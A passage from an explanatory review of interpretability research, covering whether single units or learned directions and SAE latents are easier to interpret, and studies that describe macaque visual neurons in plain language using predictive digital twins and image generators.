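If the responses are (2, 1) and (1, 2), however, rotating them by 10 degrees gives about (1.80, 1.33) and (0.64, 2.14). These values are all positive, and the total activity and similarities are unchanged, so the individual tuning curves are arbitrary. Dorrell and colleagues show that if the tuning curves differ enough from one another, every optimal solution contains the same set of curves.

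This justifies measuring tuning curves, but a uniquely determined neuron can still respond to several features. In a related model by the same researchers, whether each neuron encodes a single source of variation in the data depends on how the sources vary together and how similarly the input encodes them. If the conditions for single-source neurons aren't met, the most efficient neurons mix sources.

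The theory also applies to a different case from the toy networks. Superposition arises when features outnumber dimensions, but the theory's main reformulation requires more neurons than data points, and the related model has more neurons than sources. Trained networks also may not reach the most efficient solution.

### Which basis people understand better

A basis is a set of directions used to describe a layer, such as its units or learned directions. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested whether people understand units or learned directions better. They used Borowski and colleagues' task, with photographs as references.

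They studied 80 units in ResNet-50 and 80 in VGG16, an older image classifier. Each unit was paired with a learned direction, which they found as follows:

1. Take the 300 photographs that most activate the unit.
2. Collect the whole layer's activations on these photographs in a matrix A.
3. Approximate A by ZDᵀ, where Z and D contain no negative numbers. This method is called non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). The ten columns of D are directions, and Z records how strongly each one is present.
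4. Choose the direction that is most often the strongest in the 300 photographs.

The researchers recruited 481 people for three experiments and kept the results of 392. Each person completed 40 trials, judging either units or learned directions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where 50% is chance.

| Experiment | Network | Units | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet-50 | 78.8 ± 1.5 | 83.5 ± 1.4 |
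| II | ResNet-50 | 76.2 ± 1.6 | 85.1 ± 1.4 |
| III | VGG16 | 77.1 ± 1.6 | 81.5 ± 1.5 |

Experiments II and III made it harder for participants to choose by elimination. The researchers picked weakly activating photographs showing the same kinds of object as the strongly activating ones, so that participants couldn't reject a query by its subject alone. This widened the gap for ResNet-50 from 4.7 to 8.9 percentage points, although the researchers think the control only partly worked.

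Learned directions became easier to interpret in deeper layers (correlations of 0.35 for ResNet-50 and 0.38 for VGG16). The corresponding trends for units were weaker and not significant after correction for multiple tests.

The choice of basis also changed which network seemed easier to interpret. With units, people did about equally well on the two networks. With learned directions, they did better on ResNet-50. Colin and colleagues suggest that this is because ResNet-50 spreads its features over more units. They measured how far each learned direction d is concentrated in single units:

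(√n − ‖d‖₁/‖d‖₂) / (√n − 1)

Here n is the number of units in the layer, ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the weights and ‖d‖₂ is the length of d. The score is 1 for a single unit and 0 for an even spread over the layer. It averaged 0.40 for ResNet-50 and 0.45 for VGG16. In a layer of 256 units, a direction spread evenly over 100 units would score 0.40, and one spread evenly over about 86 would score 0.45. By this measure, the directions in both networks are far from single units.

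The comparison probably favours the learned directions somewhat. NMF divides a unit's top photographs into ten patterns, and the experiment tests only the most common one. Any method that selected a more uniform subset of the photographs might make the task easier, whether or not the network used that direction. A control with photographs grouped by visual similarity alone would show how much of the gain comes from the selection. The experiment also tests only strong activations, so it doesn't show that people understood the rest of a direction's tuning.

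The researchers checked whether the directions mattered to the network by estimating how strongly each one influenced the score of the predicted class. They found no significant difference between directions and units in ResNet-50, and a slight advantage for directions in VGG16.

Evidence on language models supports the same conclusion but is more limited. According to Colin and colleagues, Bricken and colleagues (2023) compared 162 neurons and SAE latents using examples from the whole activation range and found the latents much easier to interpret, but a single author did all the rating.

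### Does each SAE latent have one meaning?

*Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that many learned features have a much more consistent meaning than neurons, and that some demonstrably influence a model's behaviour. An ideal SAE for the pentagon would have five latents, one per feature. But an SAE is trained to reconstruct its input accurately from a sparse code, which isn't quite the same as finding the network's features.

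Suppose features 2 and 3 often appear together, and the penalty is the sum of the latents' values. Two separate latents, each with a value of 1, give a penalty of 2. One latent halfway between the two directions needs a value of only 1.62 to produce the same activations, so the penalty favours learning a latent for the combination. The input that most strongly activates this latent would show both features and could suggest that the network represents them as one.

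An SAE may also split one feature among several latents. This may be why experts labelled many latents "plural nouns", though the label may instead have missed real differences between them.

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) reports a clearer case of splitting. It studies latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens, mostly in Gemma 2 2B. These latents tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A latent's activation can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that varies in both directions. Describing each latent separately hides that both represent the same quantity.

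Such dense latents reflect signals in the model rather than a fault of SAE training. When the researchers removed the directions of the dense latents from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what remained, very few dense latents appeared. When they removed the directions of an equal number of sparse latents instead, the dense ones came back. Several of the dense signals have a recognisable role, such as tracking the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph.

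Other dense latents seem to change their meaning with the text. In one passage, one latent of a pair was active on facts about a casino and the other on the search for a buyer. In another passage, the same two latents were active on healthcare and on a press conference. The researchers strengthened one latent of a pair while the model continued a passage, and a language model judged which latent's examples the continuation matched. For the 11 most responsive pairs, the judge was undecided in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same passage, and in 53% to 80% when they came from elsewhere.

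Part of that difference is to be expected, because a continuation usually resembles its own passage more than an unrelated one. Sun and colleagues also can't rule out that each latent has a single abstract meaning that is hard to put into words. But if they are right that the meaning varies, a search for the latent's preferred input would return one passage's subject and miss the latent's general role. Relying on a single corpus caused a similar problem for BERT's neurons.

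Coherent examples also don't prove that a latent reflects something the network learned. Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with almost random directions can do nearly as well as trained ones on common evaluations. Another control is to train an SAE on a network with random weights. Similar inputs tend to produce similar activations even in an untrained network, so some of this SAE's latents would probably have coherent top examples too. Researchers can credit the network's training only with coherence beyond this baseline.

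### Effects on the rest of the network

A preferred input shows what activates a latent, but not what effect the latent then has, which is sometimes more important. Sun and colleagues also studied latents whose encoder weights align unusually strongly with directions that the model's final layer almost ignores when it scores possible next tokens. Both the text that activates these latents and the tokens they make more likely are hard to interpret.

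Removing one pair of these latents made the model's predictions more confident. No example text would have revealed that they lower confidence. The pair probably does this through RMSNorm, a step that divides the activations by their overall size. A large value in an otherwise ignored direction makes everything else smaller after the division. If the scores of two possible tokens shrink from 4 and 0 to 2 and 0, for example, the probability of the first falls from 98% to 88%. With the RMSNorm scaling held fixed, removing the latents had much less effect.

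Testing what a feature causes also requires the right directions in activation space. A common test is to run a network on two inputs, copy part of the activations from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as expected. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) shows that this test can fail when researchers copy single neurons, even though the network contains the variable they are looking for.

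Suppose two neurons store the variables a and b as 0.71(a − b) and 0.71(a + b). In the first run a and b are both 1, and in the second a is 0 and b is 1. Copying the first neuron's value from the second run into the first run gives a = 0.5 and b = 1.5, which matches neither run. Copying only the component along the direction for a changes a to 0 and leaves b at 1. A researcher who copied only single neurons would wrongly conclude that the network had no separate variable for a.

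There may not be one correct set of directions for a whole layer, either. Anthropic distinguishes superposition from composition, two ideas covered by the term "distributed representation". In composition, a network represents a red triangle by combining its representations of red and of triangles. A later part of the network that responds to anything red would use the direction for red, so describing the layer by colours and shapes would explain that part simply. A part that stores a fact about red triangles would use the combination, so describing the layer by whole objects would suit that part.

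Some researchers try to avoid these problems by building networks differently. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes designs that restrict how many weights or neurons can help process any one input, which limits how many units can share a feature. Fewer connections should make it easier to follow a unit's effects through the network. But a small circuit can still contain polysemantic units, so researchers still need to check what else each unit responds to.

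## Describing monkey visual neurons in words

Neuroscientists usually have to study whichever neurons their recordings pick up, while researchers who study artificial networks can choose any unit or other direction in a layer. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) tested whether a short paragraph of ordinary language can accurately describe what a recorded neuron responds to most strongly. They studied macaque neurons in V1, where the cortex begins to process visual information, and in V4, a later stage. Their method builds on earlier ways of finding images that excite neurons.

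### From hand-picked images to optimised ones

For decades, neuroscientists chose test images based on intuition and earlier findings, as Hubel and Wiesel had done. They can keep a stable recording only for a limited time, which limits how many images they can show a neuron. The typical number is between 100 and 10,000, according to Xiao and Kreiman (2019) in *Gradient-Free Activation Maximization for Identifying Effective Stimuli*, so an experiment can easily miss what the neuron responds to most.

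Activation maximisation could find better images, but it normally needs a gradient, and nobody knows the brain's connections well enough to calculate one. XDream is a search that only needs to know how strongly the neuron fired:

1. Start with a set of random codes for an image generator (the one that Dosovitskiy and Brox trained to run CaffeNet in reverse).
2. Turn the codes into images, show them to the animal and record the neuron's response to each.
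3. Use a genetic algorithm to produce new codes by combining and slightly changing the most successful ones.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the responses stop rising.

*Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network* (Ponce, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) used this search on neurons in macaque V1 and inferior temporal cortex, an area beyond V4. The evolved images excited the neurons more than large numbers of natural images did. Some of them resembled animals or people the monkeys knew. The more a new image resembled a neuron's evolved image, the more strongly the neuron responded, so the evolved images also helped predict responses below the maximum.

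Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, measured the advantage of generated images over photographs on units of artificial networks, which they could test on all of ImageNet. For CaffeNet's goldfish output, the best of 10,000 random photographs produced an activation of 30.67, and the best of all 1.4 million produced 40.55. XDream reached 72.42 after trying 10,000 images. In the early layers of two other networks, however, it did not significantly beat the best of 10,000 random photographs.

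Another solution is to train a network to predict the neurons' responses, optimise images on the network, and then show those images to the animal. Walker, Sinz, Cobos and their colleagues did this in 2019 in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*. They showed mice photographs for 500 milliseconds each and recorded from neurons in V1. Their network had three convolutional layers that all neurons shared, followed by a separate linear readout for each neuron. According to the preprint, the optimised images drove their target neurons significantly better than the best stimuli from linear models. Medical Xpress (2019) quotes Sinz as saying that some neurons preferred checkerboards or sharp corners to the simple edges the researchers had expected.

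*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026) used the same loop, with 5,100 photographs and thousands of neurons, to study which changes to an image leave a neuron's response intact. Neurons tended to tolerate more change than the neurons that sent them signals, a difference that a single best image would not reveal.

In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) used optimised images to push activity at chosen recording sites in macaque V4 beyond its naturally occurring level. They also tried to control whole groups of neurons, for example by exciting one site while keeping its neighbours quiet. They achieved far more independent control than earlier methods, though they describe it as imperfect. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution* describes what appear to be the same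 recordings, taken from three monkeys that saw 640 grey-scale pictures of objects on random backgrounds, each shown 31 to 51 times.

### From photographs to a paragraph and back

Lad and colleagues also began with a predictive model, which they call a digital twin. It learned from recordings of monkeys looking at natural images, in grey for V1 and in colour for V4. For V4, the model takes the activations h(x) from a middle layer of a ResNet-50 and predicts neuron i's response as

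r_i(x) = w_i · h(x) + b_i

where w_i and b_i are learned from the recordings. In the model, each V4 neuron is therefore a direction across many artificial units. The V1 model uses the first layer of a different image network.

The researchers kept only neurons for which the predicted and recorded responses to new images had a correlation above 0.4. This left 438 V1 neurons, or 84% of those recorded, and 205 V4 neurons, or 52%. The rest of the procedure was as follows:

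1. Gemini 3.0 Pro, a general-purpose AI model, describes photographs in enough detail for someone to redraw them.
2. The digital twin predicts each neuron's response to 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, after a correction for contrast. The program keeps the 15 that excite the neuron most and the 15 that excite it least.
3. Gemini reads the captions of each set, without the pictures, and writes a paragraph about what they share. The paragraph covers shapes, colours, size and position, and what can vary without affecting the response.
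4. Gemini turns each paragraph into 15 varied prompts, and the image generator Imagen 4.0 makes a picture from each.
5. The program rotates each picture to any angle, shifts it by up to 1.5% and rescales it by up to 10%. It keeps the version with the most extreme predicted response.
6. The researchers check where this response falls in the range of predicted responses to the 1.2 million photographs.

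They described the least exciting photographs only for neurons whose background activity was high enough for an image to suppress. Gemini wrote each paragraph once and did not revise it after the test.

The paragraphs about V1 neurons mostly mentioned the direction of edges, the fineness of patterns, and whether a feature was lighter or darker than its background. Neuroscientists had known about these properties for decades, but the researchers had not told Gemini about them. The paragraphs about V4 neurons described combinations of shape, colour and texture. One V4 neuron, for example, seemed to respond to round, glossy, eye-like forms.

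### How often the descriptions worked

The table shows how often a neuron's response to its best generated picture reached the most extreme 5% or 1% of responses to photographs. The control applied the same rotations, shifts and rescaling to random photographs.

| Area and target | Neurons | Extreme 5% | Control | Extreme 1% | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4, excitation | 205 | 96.1% | 8.8% | 84.4% | 0.0% |
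| V4, suppression | 166 | 97.6% | 13.3% | 78.9% | 0.0% |
| V1, excitation | 438 | 96.1% | 8.1% | 80.6% | 0.7% |
| V1, suppression | 343 | 56.6% | 23.5% | 47.8% | 4.0% |

These percentages leave out the neurons that the digital twin could not predict well. Of all recorded neurons, about 81% in V1 and 50% in V4 had exciting descriptions that met the 5% standard. The excluded neurons may have had noisy recordings, or their tuning may have been harder to model and perhaps harder to describe.

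The control also seems too easy to beat. A random photograph has a 5% chance of falling in the top 5%, so the best of 15 would fall there for about 54% of neurons (1 − 0.95¹⁵), even without rotation. The control for V4 reached only 8.8%, so it can't have been the best of 15 random photographs. A fairer comparison still favours the descriptions in the top 1%. The best of 15 random photographs would reach the top 1% for about 14% of neurons, while the V4 descriptions did so for 84.4%. Rotating and shifting the photographs would raise the 14%, but probably not to 84.4%.

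For suppression in V1, the 56.6% is hardly better than the 54% expected from 15 random photographs. The 47.8% in the lowest 1% is more impressive. The descriptions seem to have worked very well for about half of these neurons and failed for most of the others.

Even the extreme 1% is a broad target because it contains 12,000 photographs, while each description came from only 15. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that a generated picture can pass the test and still excite the neuron less than the original photographs do. They did not directly compare the generated pictures with the originals.

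### What the failures looked like

Some generated pictures captured only part of a neuron's tuning. For the neuron that preferred eye-like forms, the pictures showed the right kind of object but did not reflect how little the background colour mattered. Descriptions also often failed to specify a feature's position, size or orientation, so the researchers added the rotations and shifts to correct for this.

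That correction weakens the test for V1. Many V1 neurons respond to edges at a particular angle, but the program tries every angle and keeps the best. A paragraph that described a neuron's preferred edge as vertical could therefore pass even if the neuron preferred horizontal edges. The 96.1% for V1 shows that the paragraphs described a suitable kind of pattern, but not that they gave the right angle.

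Lad and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failures with suppression in V1. First, an image can be a poor match for a neuron in many ways, such as having the wrong angle or a pattern that is too fine or too coarse, and one paragraph may not cover them all. Second, exact angles and fine patterns are hard to specify in ordinary language, and image generators may not draw them accurately. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

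### Tests on the model, not on monkeys

The new pictures were never shown to the monkeys, so every success in the table is a prediction by the digital twin. Walker and colleagues and Bashivan and colleagues, by contrast, tested their pictures on animals. Lad and colleagues argue that their predictions are trustworthy because they kept only well-predicted neurons and because similar models have passed tests on living animals. This makes the results plausible, but they could still reflect errors in this particular model.

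Another concern is that the photographs came from ImageNet, which overlaps heavily with the training data of Gemini, Imagen and the ResNet-50. A feature common in ImageNet may be easy for Gemini to describe, Imagen to draw and the digital twin to recognise, even if the real neuron responds to something slightly different. Random photographs go through the same digital twin and do much worse, so shared training data can't explain the whole result. Lad and colleagues suggest repeating the test with scientific or artistic images, and with models trained on other data.

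### A pattern that beat a photograph of a face

A search without a learned image prior can go well beyond the photographs from which Lad and colleagues started. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* used gradient ascent on a model of human brain scans. The target was the average response of a whole region, which pools the activity of a very large number of neurons. The search maximised

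(mean response in the target region) − (mean response elsewhere) − 0.001‖S‖²

where S lists the strengths of the waves that make up the image. The second term discourages images that excite the whole brain, and the third is a mild penalty on strong patterns. The search also used a coarse grid of 64 by 64, which limited fine detail.

For the region that responds to faces, the predicted response was 0.339 for the optimised image, 0.080 for a photograph of a face, 0.039 for a line drawing of a face and −0.020 for random noise. The predicted response to the optimised image was about four times that to the photograph, but the comparison used only one photograph, and another might have scored higher. XDream's image for the goldfish unit was 1.8 times as effective as the best of 1.4 million photographs, and 2.4 times as effective as the best of a random 10,000.

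Colour raised the predicted response only slightly, to 0.343, but covered the face with a fine pattern that raised the model's response without looking like part of a face. An area that responds to motion had the highest response of any region, 0.490. The search used still images, yet all five runs produced streaks like those in a photograph of something moving fast. For an area that responds to places, the search produced straight parallel lines and no recognisable scenes.

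The study avoided using an image generator, so the face can't have come from one. Lad and colleagues' pictures are easier to recognise, but their procedure can't find a pattern that no caption describes, even if it excites a neuron.

No one has shown the optimised images for TRIBE v2 to people in a scanner. *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images* (2023) reports such a test with another model. For each brain region, the researchers chose the 40 photographs with the highest predicted response out of 72,000, and also generated synthetic images. The measured responses agreed well with the intended ones.

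### Mixed selectivity

Lad and colleagues conclude that individual neurons are easier to interpret than researchers have often assumed. They point out that earlier studies tested each neuron on hundreds or thousands of images and may have missed the ones that would have made its preference clear. But they say their results don't settle whether single neurons or populations carry information.

A neuron has mixed selectivity if its response depends on several properties at once, so that its activity may be ambiguous without the activity of other neurons. Suppose two neurons respond to coloured shapes as follows:

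| Object | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 2 | 1 |
| Red square | 1 | 2 |
| Green circle | 1 | 0 |
| Green square | 0 | 1 |

Neuron A responds most to red circles and least to green squares. A paragraph saying this would pass the test by Lad and colleagues for both the strongest and weakest responses. But when neuron A's activity is 1, the object could be a red square or a green circle. Adding the two neurons' activities gives 3 for anything red and 1 for anything green, so the pair identifies the colour, though neither neuron does alone.

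Neurons can also respond only to a particular combination, such as red circles. This can be useful to the rest of the brain. A cell that only adds up weighted inputs can't detect "red or round, but not both" from one neuron for red and one for round. If a third neuron responds only to red circles, the cell can do this by subtracting that neuron's activity twice. The V4 descriptions often combine shape, colour and texture, so a neuron can have mixed selectivity and still be described clearly.

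The test can also miss a neuron's other preferences. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to a centipede, a truck and a bridge. These may share a visual detail that people overlook, or they may be unrelated. Lad and colleagues asked Gemini for a single coherent description, and a neuron passed if one picture worked. A description of only one of several triggers could therefore count as a success.

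Good descriptions of a neuron's preferred and suppressing features might also predict its responses between the two extremes. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (2026), Katrin Franke and colleagues studied the neurons with background activity. According to Lad and colleagues' summary, the responses of such neurons rise roughly in a straight line and depend on how closely an image resembles both kinds of feature. A direct test would be to have Gemini use the descriptions to predict a neuron's response to randomly chosen photographs.

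Lad and colleagues examined relations between neurons by comparing the most activating photographs for every pair. They measured similarity in several ways, including by the activity the photographs produced across the population, by the wording of the descriptions, and by the images themselves. In V4, the similarities based on activity correlated at 0.36 with those based on descriptions and at 0.52 with those based on images. In V1, the correlations were 0.23 and 0.62. All four were far above chance, so the descriptions preserve some of the relations between neurons, but they lose much of what the images contain. The researchers used only each neuron's most activating photographs and did not test how the population represents an ordinary scene.

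### A defence of single neurons

Even if populations of neurons carry the information, the tuning of single neurons may show how a brain computes. Whittington and Dorrell (2026) argue in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* that this is because firing rates can't be negative and activity uses energy, which are the limits in Dorrell and colleagues' theory of efficient codes.

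A calculation shows how these limits shape tuning. Suppose two neurons represent two independent quantities, a and b, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. If one neuron represents a and the other b, the average sum of their squared activities is 0.67. Rotating this code by 45 degrees gives 0.71(a + b) and 0.71(a − b). The second value can be as low as −0.71, so that neuron needs an extra 0.71 of constant activity to avoid going negative, which raises the average to 1.17. Giving each quantity its own neuron therefore takes less activity. But if a and b are always equal, the second value is always zero, so no constant activity is needed and both codes have the same average.

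Whittington and Dorrell also describe a small network that sorts four points into two classes. In two dimensions, each class occupies two opposite corners of a square, so no straight line separates them. A third dimension separates the classes by a distance Δ. When Δ is large, the network uses this difference and needs only two hidden neurons, but when Δ is small, it uses four, one for each point. The individual neurons show which method the network has learned.

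Whittington and Dorrell's biological examples include grid cells and place cells, which help animals keep track of where they are. Some common summaries of population activity look similar for the two types, but their single-cell tuning is clearly different and led researchers to different theories of what the cells do. Whittington and Dorrell admit this comparison is slightly unfair, because other population analyses can also distinguish the two types. They present single-neuron tuning as useful evidence, not as the only way to understand the brain.

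This claim is more modest than the claim that each neuron stands for one feature, and easier to defend. It also gives researchers a reason to describe neurons with mixed selectivity, since the way a neuron combines properties may reveal the method. But Whittington and Dorrell call their thesis "a long way from substantiated". Their evidence comes mainly from the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex, and they say vision needs much more work because researchers don't know the algorithm and often don't even know the task.
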